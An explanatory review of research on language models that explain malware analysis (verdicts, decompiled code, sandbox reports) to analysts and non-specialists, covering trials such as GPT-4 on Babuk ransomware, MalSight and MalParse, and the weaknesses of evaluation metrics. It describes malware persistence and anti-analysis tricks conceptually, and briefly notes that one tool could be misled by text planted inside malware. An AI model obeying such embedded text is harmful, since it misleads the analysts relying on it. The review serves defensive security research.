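# Using Language Models to Explain Malware to Non-Experts

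## Malware analysis and the people who read its results

Malware is software written to harm a computer, its data or its users. Malware analysis, the work of finding out what such a program does, is slow and takes specialist knowledge. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025), a paper on naming malware automatically, puts the time for one full analysis at hours or even days. The people who have to act on the results often didn't do the analysis themselves. An analyst on the alert desk, a company lawyer or the owner of the laptop has to decide what to do based on a label, a score or a long technical log.

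Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn that material into ordinary sentences. *SoK* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 44 papers and 18 open-source projects, traces the idea to 2022, when a research team quizzed a model called Codex about pieces of code. Codex could answer simple questions, but not reliably. The value of such sentences depends on whether they are true and useful to the reader, and both depend on what the analysis supplied to the model.

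### What an investigation produces

The quickest result of malware analysis is a verdict on whether the file is malicious. Many investigators get this from VirusTotal, a service that scans a submitted file with more than 70 antivirus scanners and, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*, displays the label each scanner gave it. Some scanners give no verdict because they cannot process the file type or run out of time, and "undetected" means only that a scanner did not find the file malicious. Researchers often summarize the results as the number of scanners that flag the file divided by the number that analysed it, so six out of 60 is 10%.

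A family name comes next. A malware family is a set of malicious files derived from the same source code, so a correct name lets an analyst look up what others have learned about related files.

Anyone who wants to know what this particular file does has to examine its code. Programmers write source code with meaningful names and comments, but a compiler turns it into processor instructions and usually drops both. A disassembler prints those instructions as text, called disassembly. A decompiler reconstructs something that looks like source code. Hu and colleagues call decompiled code "notoriously imprecise". It often has the wrong data types, and its variables have names like var1 and var2.

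The remaining products describe how the program interacts with the rest of the computer. An API call is a request to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection, and a list of these calls gives a rough outline of what the program can do or has done. A sandbox report records the files, settings, processes and connections that the program touched while it ran in a controlled environment. When VirusTotal (2017) announced that it would collect reports from several sandboxes, its examples of typical findings were the internet addresses that attackers use and the entries that keep malware running on an infected machine.

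### What each kind of analysis can miss

Static analysis means examining a program's code or file contents without running it. It produces disassembly and decompiled code. Dynamic analysis means running the program in a controlled environment and recording what happens, which produces sandbox reports. API calls can come from either kind of analysis.

Malware authors try to defeat analysis. Their most common defence against static analysis is packing, which compresses or otherwise wraps a program so that its real contents are not visible in the file. They can pack a file several times with different tools, as *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes, and analysts cannot treat every packed file as malicious. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) describes other techniques that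 corrupt the disassembler's output and leave the analyst with stretches of uninterpreted bytes.

Dynamic analysis gets round much of this, since a packed program has to unpack itself to run. But a sandbox records only what the program did during that run. *Dynamic Analysis*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists the usual reasons a run reveals nothing. The malware may detect the artificial environment and change its behaviour, or it may wait for a certain date or a command from its operator. A sandbox report that shows nothing malicious is therefore weak evidence that a program is harmless. *Using Static and Dynamic Malware features to perform Malware Ascription* (2021) recommends combining static and dynamic analysis for a fuller view, which also produces more material for somebody to read.

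### Three readers and their decisions

Reverse engineers work out what a compiled program does by reading its disassembly and decompiled code. They are usually deciding what one function does, whether it matters, and which function to open next. They can check a doubtful statement against the code, and they lose some time if it turns out to be wrong.

A security analyst triages alerts and responds to incidents. The analyst decides whether an alert is real and what to do in the next hour: disconnect the machine, search other machines for the same traces, or close the ticket. Official job descriptions assume some knowledge of malware. CISA's *Skill in performing malware analysis* lists that skill under the Defensive Cybersecurity role in the NICE Framework, the US catalogue of cybersecurity roles. However, the same entry describes the job as analysing data from defence tools to reduce risk.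 A person may do this work on alerts and logs well without being able to read decompiled code.

A non-specialist reader is a manager, lawyer, employee or home user who must act on a finding without security training. ERMProtect's *Aligning Your Incident Response Plan with NIST SP 800-61 Rev. 3*, a consultancy's guide to federal guidance on incidents, assigns lawyers to advise on liability and on whom the company must notify, privacy staff to assess whether the incident involved personal data, and executives to weigh risk against keeping the business running. A home user must decide whether to change passwords, wipe the computer or carry on. None of these people can check an explanation against the code, so they will act on it even if it is wrong.

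### One behaviour at four levels

Suppose a program on an employee's Windows laptop sets itself to start at login. All four descriptions below can be true of it at once.

| Level | Description | What the writer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| API call | The program called RegSetValueExA and stored a piece of text, the location of a program file, in the Windows registry. | The record of the call |
| Function summary | This function opens the current user's "Run" key and adds an entry that points to the program's own file. | The surrounding code |
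| Behaviour | The program starts again every time this user logs in, with this user's permissions. | How Windows treats the Run key |
| Consequence | Restarting the laptop will not get rid of the program. Until someone removes it, it can open whatever the employee can open. | Who uses the laptop and what that person has access to |

Windows keeps its settings in a database called the registry, and plenty of ordinary software writes to it. A call to the function RegSetValueExA does not by itself even show where in the registry the program wrote. Microsoft's *RegSetValueExA function (winreg.h)* explains that the program passes a "handle", a reference to a key it opened earlier. The analyst may therefore have to trace the handle back to an earlier call to learn which key it was.

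The function summary names the registry key, and small differences in that name matter. According to Microsoft's *Run and RunOnce Registry Keys*, an entry under Run starts a program at every login, whereas Windows deletes an entry under RunOnce after one use. Each key has one version for a single user and another for the whole machine. A summary that confuses the keys or their versions will read as smoothly as a correct one.

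Security analysts use the word persistence when malware sets itself to start at login. MITRE's entry for this technique, *Boot or Logon Autostart Execution*, explains that the program runs with the account's permissions and that attackers use the method to keep malware in place through reboots. But starting at login is also a documented Windows feature available to every developer. *From Registry With Love*, a guide from the security vendor Splunk, advises analysts to review a new registry entry by how common it is and by which process and account created it. Elastic's detection rule *Startup or Run Key Registry Modification* exempts certain entries written by the installer for OneDrive, Microsoft's own file-storage program. So "it starts at login" may be accurate and still not tell the analyst whether the program is malicious.

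The consequence depends on what else the program does. Center for Internet Security's *Top 10 Malware Q4 2025* (2026) describes ACR Stealer, which stays on a machine through these registry keys or the startup folder and collects sensitive files and login credentials. If the program on the laptop is ACR Stealer, the employee needs new passwords and the lawyer needs to know whether the files held personal data. Neither point can be inferred from the registry entry. A language model that sees only decompiled code might fill in the first three rows of the table, but it cannot know whose laptop it was, so it cannot fill in the row the non-specialist needs most.

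### Why a verdict is not an explanation

Joyce and colleagues use an invented scan report on a file from the Andromeda family to show the trouble with antivirus labels. Nine products flag the file. Six identify the family correctly, but they variously call it Andromeda, Androm, Gamarue or Wauchos. The seventh gives only a generic label, a trojan and a backdoor. The eighth returns a machine-learning score of 99 and no name, and the ninth names the wrong family, Zbot. A specialist would see that the products nearly agree, but a manager might take the five family names for five separate infections.

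Real reports have the same problem on a larger scale. *RawMal-TF (2025)*, a dataset paper, collected labels from 73 scanners through VirusTotal and found their wording too inconsistent to use until another program had standardised it. Some "family names" are only placeholders. McAfee's product, for instance, prints "Artemis" when it cannot be more specific. Joyce and colleagues also point out that some vendors license their engines to others and some copy other products' results, so a high count of scanners does not amount to that many independent opinions.

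Standardizing the names would not make them explain what a file did. "Andromeda" may correctly identify the file's family, but a reader who has never heard of it learns nothing about what happened on the laptop. MITRE records that Andromeda can copy itself to the disk and add a Run key so that it starts at each login. Someone has to know to look there, and then has to find out whether this particular file did so.

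For some programs, the verdict depends on who runs them. *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI* (Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-line script, labelled malicious, that clears the event logs of a Windows computer. An intruder might use it to destroy evidence, but an administrator might use it to free some space. Another script with the same label only prints a sentence on the screen. Telling readers that a script clears the event logs, rather than just that it is malicious, gives them a claim they can question and prompts them to ask who ran it and why.

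### SHAP: dividing the score among features

Before language models, researchers who wanted to explain an automatic verdict mostly explained the classifier that had produced it. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples and then gives each new file a score, here a probability between 0 and 1 that the file is malicious. Its inputs are features, meaning measurable properties of the file or of its behaviour. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides the score among the features:

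f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the classifier's score for file x, and M is the number of features. The base value φ₀ is the average score over a background set of files, which serves as the score before any of x's features are considered. Each remaining φ is the contribution of one feature. Positive contributions move the score towards "malicious" and negative ones towards "benign".

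The contributions are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. To find one feature's contribution, SHAP calculates how much the score changes when that feature is added to each combination of the other features, then takes a weighted average of the changes. Suppose there are two features and the base value is 0.60. Knowing only how often the program read files moves the score to 0.70, knowing only how often it deleted files moves it to 0.62, and knowing both gives 0.66. Reading adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.04 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.07. Deleting adds 0.02 if it comes first and subtracts 0.04 if it comes second, so its contribution is −0.01. Adding both contributions to the base value gives the full score of 0.66 (0.60 + 0.07 − 0.01).

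*Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models*, by Wang, Topolovec and colleagues, gives an example using a malicious script in PowerShell, a scripting language for administering Windows. The base value is 0.6178. The script's score is 0.64, above the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier labels it malicious. The feature "read" contributes most to the score.

All the features together moved the score only about 0.022 from the base value, which was already above the threshold. The classifier would therefore have called the script malicious without any information about it. The "read" feature had little to do with the verdict, but a manager who sees it at the top of the chart will naturally assume that the script was flagged for reading something.

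An explanation of the classifier's reasoning cannot identify which file the script read. The classifier comes from Gwak and colleagues, who logged Windows events while programs ran and counted how often each type of event occurred. One type is "Read", a file operation that harmless programs also perform all the time. The classifier used only these counts and ignored the rest of each log entry, including the file's name.

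SHAP helped Gwak and colleagues find faults in their data. Their first classifier for ordinary Windows programs was 100% accurate. SHAP showed that it relied on file and registry events, but the charts for individual benign programs showed counts of zero for all of those events, which made the team doubt the logs. The logging system had probably overwritten entries before saving them. With better logs, accuracy was 99.6%. Their first PowerShell classifier also scored 100%, and SHAP pointed to four file operations whose counts reflected where the team had collected the logs. With new data from several environments, accuracy fell to 85%. Engineers who build classifiers need this kind of information. The original charts would have shown a lawyer accurately how the classifier reached its answer, but the lawyer would have had no way to tell that the answer rested on a logging fault.

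Researchers in the field concede that SHAP is hard for non-experts to understand. Gwak and colleagues write that reading its output takes domain knowledge, whereas a person can often understand an explanation of an image classifier just by looking at it. Wang and colleagues blame the numbers and charts themselves, the indirect link between a SHAP value and any particular malicious act, and the lack of context from real incidents. In *MalGPT*, Saqib, Fung and colleagues make the same complaint about feature-highlighting methods in general. These are experts' opinions of what lay readers can follow, and the first two groups did not test the charts on lay readers. But the PowerShell example illustrates the problem well enough without a test, because a reader could understand every number in it and still not know what the script does.

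### What a language model adds

A language model starts from the program's code or the record of its behaviour and describes the program itself, whereas SHAP can describe only the classifier. It can connect a call to a key and the key to a login, and put the result in words that a manager knows. In a sample that Wang and colleagues print, Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, explains that a script takes a program hidden in a long string of encoded text, loads it into memory and runs it, which is far more informative than "read". But it describes the string only as something that "might contain malicious code or data", and it ends with stock advice to keep software up to date. Fluent writing is not evidence of accuracy, because a model learns to produce likely text, and a likely account of a function called var1 may describe some other, more familiar function. Hu and colleagues report that systems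 of this kind often hallucinate, that is, make statements that their input does not support, and that their results are hard to reproduce. Incomplete evidence can also mislead readers. If the malware recognised the sandbox and did nothing, even an accurate summary of the report can leave the lawyer believing that the laptop is clean.

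## Trials on decompiled code and API-call records

The first researchers to study the question gave a language model raw output from an analysis tool and asked it what the output meant. *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2022) tested Codex. After ChatGPT appeared, others tried the same approach on malware. Most of these trials date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date. The trials are still useful because the answers depended heavily on the form of the code and the wording of the request, and because some of the researchers asked working analysts what they thought of the text.

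### One ransomware program

Fujii and Yamagishi (2024), in *Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM*, ran the most complete of these trials, at the Japanese company Hitachi. They needed a program with a published analysis to compare the model's text with. Of 33 articles on malware that security vendors published between November 2022 and May 2023, only one met all their conditions. It identified the exact file, and they could decompile that file. The program was a version of Babuk, ransomware that encrypts the victim's files and demands payment.

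Ghidra, a free analysis tool from the US National Security Agency, split the program into 107 functions, the blocks of code that make it up. Fujii and Yamagishi set aside the standard library functions, which left 62. The whole program was far too long for GPT-4, the model they used through ChatGPT, so they submitted one function at a time. They submitted each one as decompiled code and as disassembly, with five different requests for each form, which produced 620 explanations in total.

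The two researchers then extracted 11 behaviours from the article published by the security group Cisco Talos and checked which of them appeared in GPT-4's text.

| Request to GPT-4 | Behaviours covered, decompiled code | Behaviours covered, disassembly |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the function | 9 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Explain it as a malware analyst | 10 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Summarize the function | 9 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
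| As a malware analyst, explain it with a focus on the suspicious parts | 10 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Explain it as in a malware analysis article | 10 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

The gap between the two columns comes from one program, but it is large enough to take seriously because the researchers changed only the form of the code. From decompiled code, GPT-4 described the encryption of files, the ransom note, the emptying of the recycle bin and the search for network drives in response to every request. From disassembly, the only behaviour it found every time was the deletion of volume shadow copies, backups that Windows keeps on the disk. The program probably contains that command as readable text, which survives in either form. Fujii and Yamagishi suspect that GPT-4 did badly with disassembly because so much of it is housekeeping, such as reserving memory, that has little to do with a function's purpose.

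On decompiled code, the best request led GPT-4 to describe only one more behaviour than the worst. The plain request missed a marker that the program creates, called a mutex, and the request for a summary missed the list of files that the program leaves unencrypted. A difference of one behaviour in one program is weak support for Fujii and Yamagishi's conclusion that telling the model to act as a malware analyst improves accuracy. No request led GPT-4 to describe how the program generates a random secret key for the victim, although the handling of keys can determine whether the files can be recovered without paying.

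Coverage also ignores false statements and padding, because it counts only the true things that GPT-4 mentioned somewhere in its 62 explanations. The automatic scores in the same trial were even worse measures. With the prompt to focus on suspicious parts, ROUGE, which measures shared words, was 59.9 for decompiled code and 59.4 for disassembly, even though the number of behaviours mentioned fell from ten to three.

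### How much there was to read

The paper's results table has a column headed "Average words per function", with values from 1,344 to 2,319. The value is 2,060 for the set of explanations that the researchers later gave to analysts. If these figures really are word counts, the explanation of the whole program was about 128,000 words long (62 functions × 2,060) and would take nearly nine hours to read at 240 words a minute.

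The column may well count characters instead of words. Two thousand words on one function would be unusually long for ChatGPT, and analysts complained that the text on some long functions was too brief. At six characters per word, including the space, 2,060 characters is about 340 words, and the full set would be about 21,000 words, or an hour and a half of reading. The paper does not include enough information to confirm either interpretation.

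The difference in length hardly matters to a non-specialist. Even the shorter version is as long as a booklet, and it gives 62 separate descriptions without explaining what the program as a whole does to a computer.

### What six analysts made of the text

Fujii and Yamagishi gave the explanations from the "suspicious parts" request, with a Japanese translation, to six malware analysts from four organisations within their corporate group. Two had only two or three years' experience of malware analysis and one had more than ten. Each analyst had the code open in Ghidra and the explanations in a web browser, and had to answer four questions:

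1. What type of malware is this?
2. Which function waits for commands from the attacker? (None does.)
3. Which function deletes the shadow copies?
4. Which of the listed drive letters would the program never use when it connects hidden volumes? (It might use any of them.)

The researchers designed the questions to take about an hour with ordinary static analysis. The analysts reported times between five minutes and two hours. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the text 3.83 for fluency, 3.5 for relevance, and 3.17 each for informativeness and practicality.

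These marks are good, but they reflect the analysts' impressions. All the analysts had the explanations, so there was no comparison group, and the paper doesn't report how many answers were correct. Several analysts felt that they had worked faster than usual, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure this. The questions may also have favoured GPT-4, because the third concerns shadow copies, the only behaviour it identified from both forms of the code with all five requests.

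The comments are more informative than the marks. The most experienced analyst complained that the explanations "forcefully linked unrelated items to malware behavior", and would have preferred a prompt that simply asked GPT-4 to explain the function. Fujii and Yamagishi had asked about "suspicious parts" because that request gave the best results in their first experiment. The instruction that helped GPT-4 identify malicious behaviour may also have led it to describe ordinary code as malicious. This would be unsurprising, because much of any program is routine, and a model told to concentrate on the suspicious parts of a routine function will tend to report some anyway.

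Fujii and Yamagishi write in the main text that they looked for hallucinations and found none, as far as they could confirm, but their interview records in an appendix include the remark that "some of the details were wrong, while the overview was correct". The records also mention an incorrect explanation of the settings that the program passed to a Windows function, and a warning that readers must check the code because the generated text contains guesses, some of them wrong. The researchers were mainly worried about a model inventing whole capabilities that the malware lacks, so both accounts may be honest. However, the analysts could catch the wrong details only because they had the code and knew how to read it.

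The two most experienced participants did their own analysis first, then checked the explanations for anything that differed from their understanding. The others read the explanations before or during their analysis.

According to comments in the appendix, redundant explanations of unimportant code would be especially hard for beginners, who perhaps need something more condensed. The text had no overview of the program, so the analysts had to piece one together. It was also "closed to functions", meaning that it did not cover where a function was called from or what it called. The analysts asked for a summary page and a list of suspicious places to start. No beginners took part, so these comments are specialists' guesses about what beginners need.

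Five of the six also worried about sending malware to an outside service. Malicious code sometimes contains the target organisation's name or its stolen passwords, and if these are encoded, an analyst may not notice them before submitting the file.

### What one program can show

For most questions about malware in general, this trial has a sample size of one, because all 62 functions came from the same program through the same decompiler, and all 11 behaviours came from the same article. If GPT-4 could explain only one malicious program in twenty this well, a researcher who picked a single program at random would still have a 5% chance of picking one of those.

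Babuk was chosen under conditions that excluded any program the researchers could not decompile, which favoured the kind of program a model has the best chance of explaining. GPT-4 may also have met similar code, or discussions of it, in its training data, because the Cisco Talos article concerned attackers who used leaked Babuk source code. Fujii and Yamagishi concede that their program was "not completely new" and that they cannot say whether their results would hold for malware nobody has seen before.

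A trial like this can prove that something is possible. In 2023, GPT-4 could describe most of the main behaviours of a real ransomware program from decompiled code, which many people would not have taken for granted a year earlier. The trial can also reveal a big effect within one program, such as the effect of changing the input, and turn up complaints for others to test. It cannot give an error rate or show that the text saves time, because those require more programs and a group of analysts who work without the model. Larger experiments came later, including one reported in *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026).

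In *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models (GPT-4) in Binary Reverse Engineering*, Pordanesh and Tan (2024) tested GPT-4 on basic code and then on 15 malware programs. They asked it eight yes/no questions and graded its longer explanations against a rubric. They found it proficient at understanding code in general but uneven on detailed technical and security questions.

For the malware, however, Pordanesh and Tan graded GPT-4's answers about the decompiled code against its own answers about the original source code. If GPT-4 wrongly answered both times that a program never contacts a server, the answers matched and the error went uncounted. If it was wrong about the source but right about the decompiled code, the correct answer counted as a mistake. Pordanesh and Tan admit the weakness of this design, which measures how much decompilation changes GPT-4's answers but not whether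 those answers are right.

### Training models on malicious code

GPT-4 was a general-purpose model with no special preparation for decompiled code. Other researchers tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task.

Jeremy Richards, a malware reverse engineer at the security company Arctic Wolf, described one such project at the SecTor conference in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Enhanced Malware Reverse Engineering* (Richards, 2023). The tool was for analysts, although Richards promised in his slides that language models turn complex code into "simple, layman-understandable terms". The tool ran inside Ghidra, where it gave each function a descriptive name and a short summary so that an analyst could spot the interesting ones in a long list. Analysts could correct names or summaries they disliked and send the corrections back for future training.

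Richards trained the models on decompiled functions paired with names, summaries and step-by-step descriptions. StarCoder, an open model, failed. Meta's Code Llama did better, but it needed 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to produce decent summaries. Richards recommends removing debugging messages, the lines a program prints to report its progress, from the training examples. Otherwise the model learns to rely on them instead of on the API calls, and real malware seldom prints such messages.

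The closing slide lists "confident hallucinations" among the faults of the version that Richards shared with the public. That version also repeated itself, kept going when it should have stopped, and could be misled by text inside the malware. The slides contain no test with readers, so the claim about laymen is an aspiration. *MaLAware* (Saha, Rani and Shukla, 2025), which introduces a rival tool, describes Richards's output as technical and lacking explanations that a non-technical audience could use. That seems fair, since Richards's tool describes one function at a time, although Saha and colleagues did not test it on such an audience either.

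*MALSIGHT* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger project of the same kind, which responds to the complaint that explanations stopped at the edge of a function. Its system follows the calls between functions. It first summarizes the functions that call no others and inserts each summary as a note wherever another function calls that code. Then it summarizes the callers, and so on up to the main function. If the system has already found that sub_4061C0 encrypts a file, the function that calls sub_4061C0 is easier to explain. The system also picks out API calls and revealing text in the code and searches GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for similar code with comments.

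To train their model, Lu and colleagues collected source code from 2,289 GitHub repositories that they had judged to be malware. Their dataset, MalS, has 89,609 functions. Most had no usable comments, so a language model wrote the summaries and five human experts helped review and refine them. The team then trained the model further on harmless decompiled code to adapt it to decompiler output. For testing, they compiled and then decompiled 500 malicious functions from 20 repositories, so that they could still consult the original source.

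On these 500 functions, MalSight scored 62.14 out of 100 for similarity to the reference summaries, compared with 56.00 for a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. Without the notes, MalSight's score fell to 54.98. Lu and colleagues trained the metric, BLEURT-sum, for this purpose. It distinguished matching summaries from random mismatches almost perfectly, though they point out that real errors are likely to be subtler.

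The team also tried ten real malware programs, for which three reverse engineers wrote reference summaries of 79 important functions. The similarity score fell to 47.22, which Lu and colleagues attributed largely to the many long functions in real malware, since the training examples were mostly short. Processing took nearly two hours per program on average. Ten people with varied experience rated each summary as unusable (0), partly usable (50) or usable (100), and the average was 59.87. The five experts' ratings averaged 58.14, the three experienced engineers' 59.51 and the two beginners' 64.73. Two beginners are too few to establish a pattern, but if the pattern held it would be worrying, because the readers least able to spot a mistake would be the most satisfied.

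Lu and colleagues print two of these functions. They classify the summary of the first as high quality. According to that summary, the function sets a privilege, its purpose is difficult to ascertain, and it "likely retrieves or obtains professional information or status". According to the human reference, the function escalates the privileges of the malware's process. The summary partly matches the reference because it mentions privileges, but the part about professional information appears to be invented.

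The printed code obtains the privilege to shut down Windows, and its last line calls ExitWindowsEx with settings that force a restart. Neither the model nor the human experts mention the restart, though it is the only thing the function does that the computer's owner would notice. Scoring the model's output against the human summary could not have penalized the omission, because the human summary omits it too.

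According to the human summary, the other function connects to a server over the internet and requests data. MalSight's summary mentions the connection in the middle of a rambling passage about strings and exceptions, but it ends with "Delete the server", which matches nothing in the human summary. A manager might take this to mean that a server had been deleted, though an engineer would dismiss it as noise.

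### From functions to a whole app

Summaries of summaries can also produce the overview that Fujii and Yamagishi's analysts wanted. *Exploring Large Language Models for Semantic Analysis and Categorization of Android Malware* (Walton, Khatun and colleagues, 2025) tests this on phone apps with a system called MalParse. Android apps are usually written in Java, which groups functions into classes and classes into packages. MalParse decompiles the app and has GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, summarize every function. The model then combines these into a summary of each class, and the class summaries into a summary of the package, with a verdict on whether the app is malicious. An analyst who doubts the verdict can trace it back to the code.

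Walton and colleagues tested the model's verdicts on 100 malicious apps and 100 popular harmless ones, such as Facebook and YouTube. They varied how much guidance they gave the model about what to look for.

| Guidance in the request | Malicious apps flagged, of 100 | Harmless apps flagged, of 100 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 | 49.5% |
| Sensitive API calls and permissions | 22 | 10 | 56% |
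| Suspicious activities and types of malware | 78 | 24 | 77% |

Without guidance, the model described nearly every app as harmless and did no better than chance. With a list of sensitive API calls, it tended to treat any app that used Java reflection, a legitimate technique for choosing code while the program runs, as malware. The fullest guidance raised the number of malicious apps detected from 7 to 78 but tripled the false alarms. The experienced analyst had complained about this same trade-off.

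False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where malicious apps are rare. Suppose 100 apps in 10,000 are malicious and the same rates hold. MalParse would flag 78 of the malicious apps and 2,376 of the harmless ones, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct. Every warning, including the false ones, would come with a fluent summary of the reasons for suspicion, which could make it more convincing than a score alone.

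Walton and colleagues rely on a worked example to show the quality of the summaries. In a malicious app, one function loads outside code while the app runs and uses it to gain "root" access, or full control of the phone. The function summary correctly mentions the loading of outside code. The class summary adds that the code manages root access and can modify system settings. The package summary classifies the app as malware and gives root access as the main reason. The chain of summaries works in this example and could plausibly save a reverse engineer hours.

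However, the class and package summaries both carry a label for exploiting the phone's resources, and none of the function summaries that Walton and colleagues print describes such behavior. The label seems to have first appeared in the class summary and then been repeated in the package summary. Each step of summarizing shortens the text but also removes some of the detail that would expose a mistake. An analyst can check the label against the function summaries and find no support for it, but someone who reads only the package summary, the one level short enough for a non-specialist, will take it as a finding.

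### Text written for a classifier

A sandbox can log a program's API calls even when the program is packed, so these records avoid the difficulties of decompiled code. In *Prompt Engineering-assisted Malware Dynamic Analysis Using GPT-4*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain such records in English. But they aimed to detect malware, and no person had to read the explanations.

1. A sandbox runs the program and lists its API calls in order. The system uses 100 calls from each list.
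2. GPT-4 receives the name of each distinct call and writes an explanation of up to 100 words. The system stores the explanation and reuses it whenever the same call appears again, in any program.
3. BERT, an older language model from Google, cuts the explanation into words and fragments of words, and turns each one into 768 numbers that reflect its meaning and context. With a fixed length of 102 pieces, every API call becomes a table of 102 × 768 numbers.
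4. The system stacks the tables in the order of the calls. One program is now a block of 100 × 102 × 768 numbers, nearly eight million in all.
5. A convolutional neural network, a classifier that looks for local patterns, learns from labelled examples which blocks come from malware.

Describing API calls in English helps a classifier handle calls that were missing from its training data. Earlier classifiers learned the numbers for each call from that data, so they had nothing useful for a new call. In one of Yan and colleagues' datasets, about 15% of the distinct calls were missing from the training portion. GPT-4 can describe these calls, and similar descriptions lead to similar numbers. For instance, Windows has two versions of a function that reads a registry value, which differ only in how they encode text. On a scale where 1 means identical, their numbers had a similarity of 0.85 in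 Yan and colleagues' system. In TextCNN, an earlier type of classifier, the similarity was −0.13, which is what one might expect for unrelated functions.

Detection improved modestly when the training and test programs came from the same collection. On Aliyun, a set of 13,887 programs, the system distinguished malware from harmless software with 95.61% accuracy, compared with 94.53% for TextCNN. On Catak, where the task was to sort malware into eight types, it reached 62.03%, compared with 49.65% for the best earlier method. On GraphMal it scored 99.45%, level with an earlier method, but 97.54% of that collection is malware, so labeling every program as malware would have done nearly as well.

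Some trials trained the system on one collection and tested it on another. Trained on Aliyun, it caught 99.04% of the malware in VirusSample, which has thousands of API calls that Aliyun lacks, while TextCNN caught 24.19%. But VirusSample contains no harmless programs, so this test cannot measure false alarms, and a system that always answered "malware" would again have scored 100%. On GraphMal, which includes some harmless software, the system trained on Aliyun caught only 30.58% of the malware. The method probably helps with unfamiliar calls, but the near-perfect numbers overstate how much.

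The English text still does not explain the malware, because GPT-4 receives only the name of a Windows function and not the program that calls it. Its explanation of the function is the same whether the caller is ransomware or a calculator. The text cannot include which file the program opened, what it did next, or whether any of it was harmful. A person who read the explanations for all 100 calls would read up to 10,000 words about Windows programming and learn nothing about the incident.

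Yan and colleagues' example of a good explanation, for the call NtClose, shows how far the two purposes diverge. A program uses NtClose to release a handle it no longer needs. Asked directly, GPT-4 compared this to closing a door after leaving a room. Yan and colleagues mark that passage as redundant, along with line breaks and formatting that would interfere with BERT's processing. Their preferred answer is 84 words long and omits the comparison, which for a newcomer was the most helpful sentence in either version. It also includes the misleading claim that proper use of NtClose ensures that no unauthorized processes are left running. Closing a handle to a process does not stop the process.

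The classifier also loses little accuracy when the explanations are poor. When Yan and colleagues took the explanations from a Windows reference manual instead, 79% of the calls had no entry, yet accuracy at sorting the Aliyun programs into types dropped only from 85.89% to 83.15%. A human reader would have given up with four-fifths of an explanation missing, but the classifier only needs text that consistently distinguishes one call from another. Explanations that are consistently wrong may therefore work as well as correct ones.

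A record of a program's behaviour can also be turned into a report for people to read. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) describes a system that logs the requests Linux malware makes to the operating system while it runs, converts them into natural-language descriptions, and uses those to generate a detailed threat report on the program. The survey's results table gives an accuracy figure for each malware detector listed beside this system, but only a dash for the system itself. A detection rate would not have measured the quality of its reports.

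## Explanations written for non-specialists and scored against reference texts

Researchers usually judge an explanation by comparing it with a reference text. Someone writes a description of what each malicious file does, and software measures how closely the model's explanation resembles it. The method is cheap and fast, and it doesn't require people to read the explanations to score them.

Four projects from 2025 and 2026 include managers, lawyers or ordinary computer users among their intended readers. Three of them score explanations by their similarity to a reference text, and the fourth relies mainly on a formula for reading difficulty. None of the researchers report showing an explanation to anyone in these groups.

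### ROUGE, BERTScore and reading ease

ROUGE measures how much wording an explanation shares with a reference text. ROUGE-1 is the fraction of the reference's words that also occur in the explanation. ROUGE-2 is the same fraction for pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Researchers often average each fraction with the corresponding fraction of the explanation that occurs in the reference. Scores range from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical wording).

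Word counts handle paraphrase badly. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example "people like foreign cars". Two older word-matching scores rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to it than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore, their alternative, compares meanings instead:

1. BERT or a similar model turns each word, or fragment of a word, into numbers that reflect its meaning, as in Yan and colleagues' classifier.
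2. The program pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word in the explanation. The average similarity of these pairs is the recall, R.
3. It then pairs each word of the explanation with the most similar word in the reference. That average is the precision, P.
4. The final score combines the two: F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, and it agreed with human judges better than earlier scores did. It is a reasonable tool for ranking systems that all translate the same sentences.

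BERTScore values are easy to misread. In theory they range from −1 to 1, but according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the metric's inventors, scores from RoBERTa-large often fall between 0.85 and 0.95. RoBERTa-large is the language model they use for English. To correct for this narrow range, they compute the average score b for randomly paired sentences and report (score − b) / (1 − b) instead. In an example on the software's PyPI download page, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759. This implies that b, the typical score for two unrelated English sentences, is about 0.83. The version distributed by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, doesn't rescale scores by default, so a published score of 0.83 may describe two unrelated texts.

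Reading ease needs no reference text. Rudolf Flesch's formula of 1948 uses only the length of sentences and words:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means the text is easier to read. Text that scores between 60 and 70 counts as plain English, text between 30 and 50 is difficult, and text below 30 is very difficult, at the level of a scientific paper.

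All these scores can miss a false statement. Suppose the reference is "The malware sent no customer records back to its operator", and two models produce the sentences below.

| Sentence | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The malware sent all customer records back to its operator. | No | 0.90 | 0.78 | 52.9 |
| Hackers did not receive any client data. | Yes | 0 | 0 | 54.7 |

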